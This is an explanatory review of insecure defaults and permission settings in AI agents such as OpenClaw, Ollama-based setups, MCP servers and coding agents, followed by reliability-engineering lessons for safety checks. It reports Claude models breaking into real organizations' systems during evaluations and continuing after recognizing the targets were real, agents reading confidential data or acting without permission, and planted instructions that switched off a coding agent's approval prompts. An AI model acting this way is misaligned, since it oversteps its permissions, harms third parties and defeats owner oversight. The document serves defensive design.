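Reports from users and developers describe what people noticed while running the software. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models flagged posts that might concern security, and people then reviewed the 1,218 that both had flagged and kept 162. The researchers also reviewed 358 security-labelled issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180.

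Two annotators classified each report with a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, giving it several labels where needed, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 521 labels, 184 (35.3%) concerned access, followed by exposure of sensitive data (18.4%) and injection of untrusted content (16.7%).

The access category covers open gateways, weak logins and permissive defaults, but also agents that do more than their owners intended. One user, for example, complained that an agent had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The share of reports that concern defaults is therefore smaller than 35.3%, though the study doesn't report it.

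Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and they warn against treating the percentages as prevalence. The reports are also not fully independent of the scans, because people post about what they have read. One post in the study mentions "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", a figure that was already circulating in the security press.

### Demonstrated harm

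This literature reports many more possible harms than confirmed losses. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open MCP servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. However, one server, which a company had meant for internal use, gave access to over 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers showed that anyone could read the records, but did not show that anyone else had.

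SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw instances to earlier breaches. This doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, since a breach might have happened before OpenClaw was installed or through other software.

Decoys show whether attackers are trying to exploit insecure defaults. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) reports that the monitoring firm GreyNoise set up decoy MCP servers, including one without a login and one with a deliberately exposed key, and saw no attacks specific to MCP. In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy attracted a malicious agent that looks for exposed AI services, steals credentials and uses the machines to mine cryptocurrency. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests to the decoy but did not say how many real victims there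 were. The GreyNoise and Symantec decoys imitated different services, so comparing them can't show how much attacks increased.

The best-documented harm came from an AI developer's own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The test machines were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they were left connected after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. Anthropic calls the internet access a misconfiguration and does not say whether it began as a default.

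The prompt stated that the models had no internet access. This did not block their access, and it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them, about four in every 100,000. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and in four of the six runs the model continued after recognizing that its target was real. The company was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organization METR when it published the statement.

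Insecure settings at the affected organizations also contributed, since the models got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords and services without authentication. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described similar cases in October. In those cases, agents from several AI providers had used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions during tests to read personal and confidential data at Indian organizations.

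None of the organizations in the Anthropic and Indian cases had detected the access. They learned of it because AI developers had records of their agents' actions and chose to disclose the access. A criminal would not have told them, so the small number of confirmed losses is weak evidence that losses are rare.

### Laptop settings on a public server

The usual cause of exposure is a setting that makes sense on one developer's machine and stays in place when the program moves to a public server. Xu and colleagues describe how this happens with Ollama. It accepts connections only from the same machine when installed directly, but the standard command for running it in Docker, a container system, includes the option `-p 11434:11434`, which opens the port on all of the host's network interfaces. The option `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` would keep it local. Tutorials also tell users to set `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`,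 which makes Ollama listen on every interface, so that a second computer can connect.

Behind a home router, either choice usually opens Ollama only to other devices in the house. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, it opens Ollama to the whole internet.

An MCP server can similarly lose its protection when a developer moves it to the cloud. Padilla explains that a local server runs as a child process of the agent program and other machines can't reach it, so a login would add little. A cloud platform gives the server a public address without requiring a login, and MCP leaves authorization optional. Techzine likewise attributes the exposure of OpenClaw agents to hurried installation on rented servers.

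SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's defaults more directly, claiming that the program listens on all network interfaces when first installed (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenClaw's documentation describes this default only for containers. The default may have changed since February, or SecurityScorecard may have generalized from containers.

The evidence for this cause is indirect, because scans don't record why an operator chose a setting. But the five networks with the most exposed Ollama services all belong to cloud or hosting companies, which is consistent with it.

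Few operators seem to update a server once it works. For five known Ollama flaws, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of addresses running a vulnerable version were later upgraded in place, though some machines may have been upgraded after changing address. Newer versions spread mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with more recent software. A safer default would probably spread the same way, protecting new installations but leaving most existing ones unchanged.

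## What should an agent permit before anyone configures it?

Before a newly installed office agent does any work, it needs settings for its secret, network address, login, tools, whether those tools may change anything, and the tokens it will present to other services.

### From the first secret to the first token

The program should generate its own gateway token or signing secret on first run, using the operating system's random number generator, so that the owner doesn't have to invent a password. OpenClaw's set-up routine creates a token even when the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, so local programs have to authenticate too. Luz's attack through the owner's browser shows why local connections should require authentication.

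Next, the program opens a network port. If it listens only on the loopback address, a mistake in a later step exposes the agent to one machine instead of the whole internet. If the owner lets other machines connect, the program should refuse to start unless it requires a login. A warning is weaker, because a program that starts anyway gives its owner little reason to read the log.

Containers make the local-only default inconvenient. Inside a container, the loopback address belongs to the container, so with Docker's usual networking the owner can't reach a gateway that listens there. OpenClaw's documentation suggests sharing the host's network or listening on every interface. The second option is reasonable if the owner publishes the port only to the host's loopback address, as in the Ollama example. If the owner forgets this, the firewall may not help, because Docker forwards traffic for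 published ports through its own rules.

A client can make a similar check before it connects. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway deployment and operations*, Claude Code refuses to sign in to a Claude apps gateway whose hostname resolves to a public IP address. A gateway can push settings to users' machines, including hooks that run shell commands, so signing in to a stranger's gateway could give the stranger control of the user's machine.

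Installing a tool should not give the agent permission to use it. Until the owner grants that permission, the host program should leave the tool out of the list it sends to the model and block any call to it that the model proposes. OpenClaw departs from this by enabling a terminal on the host machine by default in its control page. Only administrators can use the terminal, but it inherits the gateway's environment variables, which may include credentials. The sample configuration on the same documentation page shows the terminal switched off, so an owner who reads only the sample will wrongly think it is off by default.

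The first tools that the owner grants should only read. A read-only office agent can already summarize mail and find files, and its owner can judge that work before letting it send anything. Coding agents exist to change files, and many start with more. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules of six:

| Agent | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
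| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks writing | On, with a fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with a fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Blocks | Off unless the user turns it on |

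The two file columns cover only each program's built-in file tools, not shell commands. "With a fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the program offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. Read-only access can still be harmful, since an agent that can read a password file and send a message can leak the password.

Finally, the agent needs tokens for the mailbox, the file store and the partner's server. Each token should work at only one service, cover only the granted actions and expire soon. A thief who copied one of Langflow's automatic administrator tokens could have used it for up to a year. A one-hour token limits the thief to that hour, unless the thief also gets the refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login. The host program therefore has to guard the refresh token more carefully than the access tokens.

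### Unreadable, misspelt and empty settings

These rules are easy to apply when nobody has configured anything, but harder when somebody has and the program can't determine what they wanted.

A program can use its built-in minimum if no configuration file exists, but it should stop if the file exists and it can't read it, because the owner's choices may have been stricter than the defaults. In one user report collected by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code corrupted its own permission file while saving a shell command with unusual quotation marks, destroying every saved permission. In another, a model wrote malformed patterns into a settings file, which corrupted the permissions and crashed the editor.

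If an agent loses its settings file, the harm depends on what the file contained. If it loses a list of approved commands, it asks the owner to approve some of them again. If it loses a list of forbidden files, it may open them, unless it blocks everything it has no rule for. A program that edits its own settings can avoid most of this by writing a new file, reading it back, and replacing the old one only if the new one is valid.

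One user reported that when Codex couldn't use the operating system's credential store, it silently saved credentials as plain text in a file that other accounts on the machine might have been able to read. Because the program kept working, its owner had no reason to check how the credentials were stored.

A misspelt configuration key may produce no error. Suppose the office agent doesn't require scans by default and its owner writes `require_scna: true`. If the program ignores keys it doesn't recognize, it loads the file and uploads reports without scanning them. It would catch the mistake if it stopped at any unknown key and named it. But then an older version of the program may reject a file written for a newer one because of a harmless display option. Keeping the security settings in their own section, and rejecting unknown keys only there, reduces this problem.

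That check won't catch a valid key in the wrong place. OpenClaw has one pair of settings for the token or password that its gateway requires, and another for the credentials that a client sends to a remote gateway. An owner who fills in only the client's pair hasn't protected the gateway. Because OpenClaw requires a login by default, the gateway refuses connections instead of accepting everyone, so the owner soon finds the mistake.

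A correctly spelt rule can also refer to something that doesn't exist. OpenClaw's documentation warns against firewall rules that name a network interface, because interface names, such as `eth0` and `ens3`, vary between rented servers. A blocking rule that names the wrong interface may never apply, and nothing reports an error.

An agent should also check the values in its configuration. OpenClaw's gateway won't start if its token or password is blank, a published example, or the word `undefined` or `null`. A JavaScript program can easily produce those two words when it converts a missing value into text.

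An empty list can mean "nothing" or "everything", depending on how the programmer wrote the test. Both of these lines check an upload address against the office agent's list of partners:

```
if partners and address not in partners: block    # empty list: every address passes
if address not in partners: block                 # empty list: no address passes
```

The first line is convenient for people who haven't made a list yet. But if the company has only one partner on its list and removes it when the contract ends, the first line lets the agent upload to any address. An empty list should therefore always mean "nothing", and an owner who wants "everything" should have to write it out. OpenClaw uses `["*"]` for this in its list of websites that may connect to the gateway, and its documentation calls the value "an explicit allow-all policy".

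### When several files set the same permission

OpenClaw looks for its port number in a fixed order of sources and uses the first value it finds. This works for a port but can be dangerous for a permission, because one of the sources may be a file in the project folder. That file may have come from a stranger's repository, and often the agent can edit it. Zhong and colleagues list a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in which planted instructions made the agent change a settings file and switch off its own approval prompts.

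A safer rule lets a project file narrow what the administrator allowed but never widen it. If A is the set of actions that the administrator permits and P the set that the project file permits, then

permitted = A ∩ P

so an action needs both. A missing file has to mean different things in the two places. If there is no administrator's file, A should be the built-in minimum. If there is no project file, P should be the set of all actions, so that the intersection leaves A as it was. A shared function that treats every missing file the same way will get one of them wrong.

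A check, by contrast, applies if either file requires it. One user reported that in Cline, a coding agent, a global switch for approving tools automatically overrode stricter settings for individual tools. Under the narrowing rule, the stricter settings would have applied. The rule does reduce flexibility, since a team can't relax a limit for even one harmless project without going to the administrator. An administrator can restore some of that flexibility by listing in advance the settings that projects may relax.

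The program also should not run anything from a folder before the user has decided whether to trust it. In Claude Code, a plugin for the package manager Yarn could run before the user had answered the prompt asking whether they trusted the folder (CVE-2025-59828).

### The start-up decision for the office agent

In the following pseudocode, the built-in minimum is a local address, a required login, no tools and no partners. "Stop" means the program exits with a message naming the file or setting at fault.

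```
admin   = load(admin_file)       missing: built-in minimum     unreadable: stop
project = load(project_file)     missing: adds no limits       unreadable: stop
if either file has an unknown security setting: stop

if first run: secret = 32 random bytes, saved in the secret store
else:         secret = load(secret_store)     missing or unreadable: stop
if secret is blank, "null", "undefined" or a published example: stop

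address = admin.address, or 127.0.0.1 if not set
if address is not local and login is off: stop

tools = admin.tools ∩ project.tools
if project.tools asks for more than admin.tools: tell the owner
if "upload" is in tools, and partners is empty or no scanner is set:
    remove "upload" and tell the owner
start with tools
```

On the first day, this agent starts with a new token, accepts connections only from its own machine, and can do nothing. The owner then grants it `read mail` and `search files`, which makes it useful but still unable to send anything. Once the owner adds `upload`, a partner, and the scanner's address, it can deliver reports.

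The pseudocode stops for some errors and only removes a tool for others. An empty partner list has a clear and safe meaning, so the agent can keep reading mail while the owner fills in the list. The program stops at an unknown setting because its meaning is unclear and it might be the one that requires the scan. If the secret disappears after the first run, the program could generate a new one, but the loss may mean that someone has tampered with the store, and the owner ought to know before everyone has to log in again.

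This covers only what the program can check at start-up. A scanner that has an address now may still fail in the afternoon.

### Strict settings that miss part of the program

An owner can choose the strictest approval setting and still leave part of the agent uncontrolled. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set OpenClaw to permit only listed commands, left the list empty and told the program to ask every time. This covered command execution but not the tools that read and write files. Those tools had no approval step, and a separate option to confine them to the agent's workspace was off by default. An owner who had chosen "always ask" could reasonably have expected to be asked before the agent opened a private file.

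Rules often cover the file tools but miss the shell. Zhong and colleagues found this in 77 of their 290 reports. For example, a user forbids the agent's reading tool to open a file, and the agent prints the same file with the shell command `cat`. The user meant to protect the file, but the setting applies to only one tool. A rule that the operating system enforces on the file itself would cover both the reading tool and the shell.

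In other reports, users said the program had ignored a setting altogether:

- Claude Code read files containing secrets although the user's settings forbade it.
- Its extension for the editor VS Code ran every shell command without asking, although the default mode required approval.
- Its file-writing tool and a copy command ran without a prompt, bypassing the user's list of permitted actions.
- Copilot's agent mode read files that the user had excluded.

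These reports don't show how often settings fail, because people post when a rule fails and not when it works. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, most come from GitHub issues, and developers may have fixed some of the faults since. Zhong and colleagues classify 158 of the 290 as incidents with confirmed harm and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

Even so, they give an owner a reason to test a restriction after setting it. The owner of the office agent could put a harmless file in a forbidden folder and ask the agent to open it, first with the file tool and then through the shell. The test takes a few minutes and would have exposed several of the faults above. It is worth repeating after updates, because one user reported that Codex had begun running Docker commands without confirmation after an unannounced change to its security model.

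### How the Model Context Protocol tightened its rules

Since agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its rules influence the defaults of thousands of servers. MCP added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, four months after its first version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In June, it began to require that clients name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November revision let clients ask for permissions gradually (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

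The fifth and latest version appeared on 28 July 2026. Its rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), allow the office agent to begin read-only at a file store that it reaches over the network:

1. The agent requests a file without a token. The server refuses with status 401 and names the permission it requires, `files:read`.
2. The refusal also tells the agent's client software where to find the authorization server, which logs users in and issues tokens.
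3. The client requests a token with that permission and names the file store as the server on which it will use the token. The user approves.
4. The file store checks that the token is meant for it, and returns the file.
5. If the agent later tries to save a file, the server refuses with status 403 and names `files:write`. The client then has to request a new token that includes this permission.

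The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass them on to other services. The client must not put a token in a web address, where it could end up in logs or browser histories. The July version also ties a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), if a tool moves to a different authorization server, the client must register again and must not present its old credentials there.

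Some fallbacks are still permissive. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a permission, the client should request every permission in a published list called `scopes_supported`. This list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use. But a developer could easily take the name literally and list every permission the server offers, and the client would start with the broadest token available.

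Permissions also accumulate, because a client that requests a new one also repeats its earlier requests to avoid losing access it still needs. After a single upload, the office agent may keep requesting upload permission in every later token. To return it to read-only work, the owner has to withdraw that permission, since the protocol normally only adds permissions.

Another fallback applies when an authorization server omits its name from a reply. The server should include its name so that the client can detect a reply from an impostor. If the server has announced that it includes its name, the client must reject a reply without it. Otherwise, the client proceeds without the name. This keeps older servers working, and the protocol's developers expect to make the name mandatory in a future version.

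The largest permissive default is that authorization remains optional. A developer can follow the protocol and still publish a server that anyone can use, and Zhou and colleagues found that about 40% of the servers they measured were open in this way. Under the protocol, a server that runs as a local process of the agent program should take its credentials from the environment instead of using the protocol's login procedure, so its developer has to add a login before moving it to the cloud.

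Optional rules can still have a wide effect if common software libraries implement them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP libraries, although automated systems download the same library many times. The Model Context Protocol blog lists updated libraries alongside the new version. Practice is slower to change, and WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, says two requirements are still widely omitted: naming the target server in the request, and having the server check that the token is meant for it.

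### What OpenClaw's gateway permits today

OpenClaw's developers fixed many of the gateway's flaws one at a time in early 2026. Its current documentation describes a gateway that starts with most of its doors closed:

| Matter | If the owner sets nothing | What the owner can choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network address | Same machine only, on an ordinary computer | Local network, private network or a chosen address, each with a login |
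| Login | Required, with a token made at set-up | No login, which the set-up routine doesn't offer |
| Other websites that may connect | None on public addresses | Named sites, or all |
| Announcing itself on the local network | Only on macOS, with few details | Off, or with file paths and remote-login details |
| Browser pages from add-ons the owner installed | Off | On |
| New devices on the same machine | Approved without a question | A question for every device |
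| Terminal on the host | On, for administrators | Off |

The last two rows are the exceptions. Automatically approving devices on the same machine means the owner isn't asked each time a local program connects, but it relies on the loopback address as a sign of trust, which proxies and browsers have undermined before. The developers have narrowed that trust, so the gateway no longer treats a request as local if it was forwarded by a proxy on the same machine that the owner hasn't listed. With token or password login, the gateway refuses such a request on every route that requires its login.

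If the owner has set both a token and a password without choosing a login method, OpenClaw doesn't pick one, and the gateway doesn't start. As with the GitHub credential, OpenClaw doesn't substitute another credential if it can't retrieve a gateway token.

Many unsafe options still exist, but their names begin with "dangerously". For example, eight chat channels have a `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching` option that restores matching by display name, which is no longer the default. An audit command lists risky settings that the owner has turned on. The owner can silence individual findings, but the audit still shows that some are silenced. One older option, which switched off the identity check for browsers, now has no effect, and a repair command deletes it from existing configurations. This also protects old installations, provided their owners update.

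The developers took the opposite approach with roles, which limit what each person on a team may do. If an existing configuration doesn't mention roles, everyone keeps the same access after an update, and the team doesn't get the new protection.

### The case for permissive defaults

Someone trying an agent for the first time wants a result within minutes. If the first attempt ends in an authentication error, they may try a competing product. Strict defaults can also interfere with later work. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes blocked test programs and access to graphics processors, so users disabled the protection completely. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

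A coding session can produce hundreds of approval prompts, and many users respond by switching to a mode that approves everything, often called "YOLO mode". Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide sensibly. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Bugs can add needless prompts, as when Claude Code ignored a user's list of approved commands and kept asking about them.

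A moderate default can protect people better than a strict one if fewer users turn it off. Suppose a strict default stops every harmful action, but 40% of users turn it off and lose all protection, while a moderate default stops 70% of harmful actions and everyone keeps it. If all users face the same risks, 40% of the harm gets through under the strict default and 30% under the moderate one. These figures are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from Zhong and colleagues' reports, which don't include users who had no trouble. But the example shows that deciding how strict a default should be requires knowing how many people will keep it.

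This is a good argument against asking about every action, but a much weaker one against the start-up rules. A generated token, a local address and a refusal to read `null` as a password require nothing from the owner in ordinary use. They cause a delay only when the owner moves the agent to a network or makes a mistake, and a short delay is most useful then.

Narrower exceptions to the approval requirement would also help. One user asked for automatic approval that lasts for a set time, a single task or a number of steps. Without such a choice, someone tired of approving every test run can only turn on automatic approval for everything. Vendors may instead remove the strict option. Another user reported that Codex's developers deliberately dropped a mode that asked before each edit, making automatic edits the default.

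Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible so that the agent needs less permission in advance. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on what looks like the real disk but holds back every change until the user reviews it, and the agent can't approve its own changes. It interrupts the user only for accesses that no rule covers, such as an attempt to read a private key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still held for review, so the user could reject them.

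YoloFS's own developers ran these tests, and a user who is tired of prompts may also skim the final review. The method works for file changes, which the system can hold back, but it can't undo the reading of a secret or recall a report from a partner's server. The office agent could therefore draft and edit reports without asking, as long as its owner can undo the edits, but it should have to ask before the first upload to each new partner.

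## What does reliability engineering teach about failing safely?

Even a well-configured office agent depends on parts that can break, such as its scanner. Reliability engineers study how parts fail, how people discover the failure, and what the rest of the machine does in the meantime. Much of their work concerns railways, chemical plants and aircraft, but many of their methods also apply to an agent's safety checks.

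### Safe states for different hazards

The US train control regulation *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems* requires that when a system fails, it enters a state that cannot cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. This is stricter than requiring the least harmful state. A stopped train usually comes close to meeting this standard, so railway engineers design signals to show "stop" when something breaks.

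Railways do this with a track circuit. A small current flows along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch), and back along the other rail. While the current holds the relay in place, the signal can show green. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect. *Part 236* of the US Code of Federal Regulations (1968) requires this "closed circuit principle" for nearly all circuits that affect train safety, and forbids designs in which a failed lamp makes a signal look less restrictive than intended. The office agent's rule "upload if the scanner has replied 'clean'" works the same way, because the agent may upload only after that reply arrives.

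Even a track circuit can fail dangerously. Rust or sand can stop the wheels from making electrical contact with the rails, and then the signal may show green with a train on the track. The rules require railways to take other precautions where they know this happens.

The safe state depends on the hazard, as it does for the lock on a fire exit. When the power fails, a spring can close a fuel valve or, if fitted the other way, open a cooling-water valve.

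### Systems that have to keep running

A train can usually stop safely when something fails, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. DSI's *Glossary of reliability terms* calls the ability to continue the mission after a failure "fail operational".

Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, explain how Airbus builds a flight-control system out of computers that stop when they fail. Each computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel with different software. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference cuts the computer's links to the outside, and a standby computer takes over almost at once. On the A340-600, any one of four computers can control pitch. Three would meet the safety objectives, and the fourth lets an airline take off with one out of order.

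A company could similarly give the office agent a second scanner so that uploads can continue when one breaks, but this helps only if the two don't fail together. On one A320 flight, both computers of one type failed after the air conditioning broke down and the temperature rose. The aircraft also had computers of another type, with different hardware and simpler software, and Traverse and colleagues cite the flight as evidence that having two types is worthwhile. NASA warns that even dissimilar spares can fail together if their power runs through one conduit. Two scanners from different vendors could also fail together if both send files to the same language model.

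### Listing what can go wrong

Engineers often look for such weaknesses with failure modes and effects analysis. NASA (2018) defines a failure mode as a particular way a failure can occur, whatever the reason. "The scanner gives no reply" is therefore one failure mode, whether the scanner has crashed or the network is down. Engineers take one part at a time, list its failure modes, and trace their effects up to the whole system.

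Three rows for the office agent might look like this:

| Part and failure mode | Effect on the company | How anyone finds out | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner gives no reply | The report is late, or goes out unscanned if the rule blocks only on "confidential" | The request times out within seconds | Hold the report and tell the owner |
| Scanner replies "clean" to every file | The partner receives confidential data | Nobody does until someone tests the scanner | Scan a known confidential sample regularly, and stop uploads if it passes |
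| Upload tool reports an error after the file has arrived | The agent sends the report again, perhaps in a different version | The partner complains | Look for the file on the partner's server before trying again |

The upload error in the last row is a common problem when programs communicate over a network. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* warns that it is not always possible to know whether something failed. For example, the sender can't tell whether the file or its confirmation was lost.

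Because the analysis takes one failure at a time, it can miss harmful combinations. Engineers therefore also use fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work backwards to everything that could cause it. For the event "a confidential file reaches the partner", one branch might combine an agent that picks the wrong file with a scanner that passes everything, though either fault alone might do no harm for months.

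### Failures that nobody notices

A chemical plant may have one system that fills a storage tank and a separate shutdown system that closes a valve if the tank gets too full. If that valve sticks open, the plant keeps running normally, and people may learn of the fault only when the tank overflows. *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*, a U.S. regulation on train-control systems, calls this kind of failure "non-self-revealing". If such a failure could combine with a second one to cause an unacceptable hazard, the train-control system must detect the second failure and reach a safe state before falsely activating any equipment.

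If the upload rule requires a "clean" result, somebody will complain when the scanner stops replying, because reports pile up. If the scanner instead passes every file, the agent keeps working as usual, so the company has to test for this failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show how to calculate the probability that a safety system will fail when needed, given how often it is tested.

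Let λ be the rate of undetected failures and T the time between tests. If the scanner worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The average over the interval is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The 2 appears because a failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the scanner stays dead for half of it. Suppose the scanner fails unnoticed once a year on average, and the agent uploads 100 reports a day:

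| Test interval | Chance that the scanner is dead (λT/2) | Dead time per year | Unprotected uploads per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 4.2% | 15 days | about 1,500 |
| One week | 0.96% | 3.5 days | about 350 |
| One day | 0.14% | 12 hours | about 50 |

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures occur at random and at a constant rate.
- Nobody notices a failure before the next test, but the test finds every failure and someone repairs it immediately.
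- Uploads are no more likely when the scanner is dead than when it works.
- λT is small. With yearly tests, the formula gives 50%, while the exact integral gives 37%.

The failure rate in the table is invented. Lundteigen and Rausand use a rate of one failure per million hours, or about one every 114 years, in an example for industrial hardware. An agent's owner would have to estimate the rate from test records, and software that changes every week may not have a constant failure rate.

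*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), limits the formula to protections that a plant needs at most once a year. An agent may use its scanner hundreds of times a day, so the company can expect some files to pass through while the scanner is not working. Here it is better to read λT/2 as the share of time the protection is not working, as Lundteigen and Rausand also do.

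The measure is also a poor fit for some software faults. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* describes it as mainly oriented towards hardware. The paper models software as having a fixed chance of failure each time it is needed. For example, a scanner that can't read text inside images has that fault from the day it is installed, so the share of files that contain such text matters more than the date of the last test.

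Similarly, running a partial test more often helps only with the faults that test can detect. HSE gives the example of a shutdown valve that the plant can test fully only every four years, with an average failure chance of 3.2%. Partly closing the valve every three months detects some faults and reduces the figure to 1.5%. Doing so every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults can be found only by the full test.

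Suppose a daily test with a plain text file would reveal 80% of the scanner's failures, and only a yearly audit would reveal the rest. The scanner would have an undetected failure of the first kind 0.11% of the time (0.8/730) and one of the second kind 10% of the time (0.2/2). It would miss some kinds of file far more often than a scanner that the company tests fully once a month. Adding a confidential image and a confidential spreadsheet to the daily test would help more than running the text test every hour.

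A second scanner also helps less than it seems to, because some failures affect both. If both must return "clean" and they fail independently, monthly tests leave a (λT)²/3, or 0.23%, chance that both have failed, where λ is each scanner's failure rate and T is the time between tests. If one failure in ten hits both scanners, for example through a faulty update to a shared list of confidential terms, the total rises to about 0.6%, mostly from these shared failures.

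Known outages can add more risk than hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the risk for a pair of protections that takes a month to repair. Running the plant without either protection during repairs adds more than 50 times as much risk as hidden failures do. Stopping the plant during repairs removes that added risk.

### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that a working program has to keep resetting. If the program crashes or hangs, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the program or switches off its output. Airbus's flight-control computers have one in each channel. The watchdog needs no information about what went wrong, but it has to run separately from the program it monitors.

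The office agent's scanner could send a signal every 10 seconds to the host program, which could withdraw upload permission after 30 seconds without one. A shorter limit would detect a crash sooner but would also withdraw permission during brief network delays. The host program would still need a "clean" reply for each upload, because the scanner might crash just after sending a signal.

A watchdog can't detect a failure if the program keeps sending signals after its real work has stopped. The scanner should therefore send the signal only after it has correctly classified two sample files, one harmless and one confidential. The scanner then has to pass a small test before each signal, so T in the formula falls from a day to seconds for faults the samples can reveal.

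### Circuit breakers

If an overloaded scanner is slow to reply, the agent may keep repeating its requests. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, warns that overload often triggers such retries, which then tend to make it worse. A circuit breaker is a piece of software that sits between the caller and the service and can stop the calls. It has three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
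- **Open:** after too many failures, for example five in a row, the breaker rejects every call immediately for a set time, such as a minute.
- **Half-open:** after that minute, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, says circuit breakers may help, depending on the problem. A breaker gives a failing scanner time to recover and saves the agent from waiting for replies that won't come, but it doesn't determine what should happen to the report.

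Software circuit breakers take their name from electrical wiring, where no current flows through an open circuit. An open circuit breaker therefore blocks calls, while a fail-open safety check lets actions through. One program can easily do both. Suppose a breaker controls calls to a scanner that checks uploads, and a programmer makes the breaker return "clean" while it is open so that work can continue. When the scanner fails, the breaker opens and blocks calls to it, and every upload goes out unscanned until the breaker closes.

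### A simple controller behind a complex one

In a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex program that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's university, describes the combined system as having the safety of the simple program and the features of the complex one.

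Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one too complicated to verify and a slow one proven correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any, then checks the order in a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system always sorts correctly, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

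A flight controller's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the correct one. Simplex instead checks where the command would lead. Let x be the aircraft's current state, u the complex controller's command, and f(x, u) the state that would follow. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft stable. Then

use u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise let the simple controller act

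The complex controller may make poor choices as long as the simple one can still recover from them. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is new and elaborate. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

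Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the switch between them, the simple part must run in time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to withstand. An agent that can edit its own safety settings would violate the first requirement.

### Why rarely used fallbacks fail

Simplex depends on a backup, but AWS almost never uses fallbacks, which are different ways of getting the same result when the normal one fails. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why, using an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001. The site had started showing shipping speeds next to products. The web servers got the speeds from a cache, a store of recent answers, because the main database couldn't handle so many requests. If the cache failed, each server queried the database directly.

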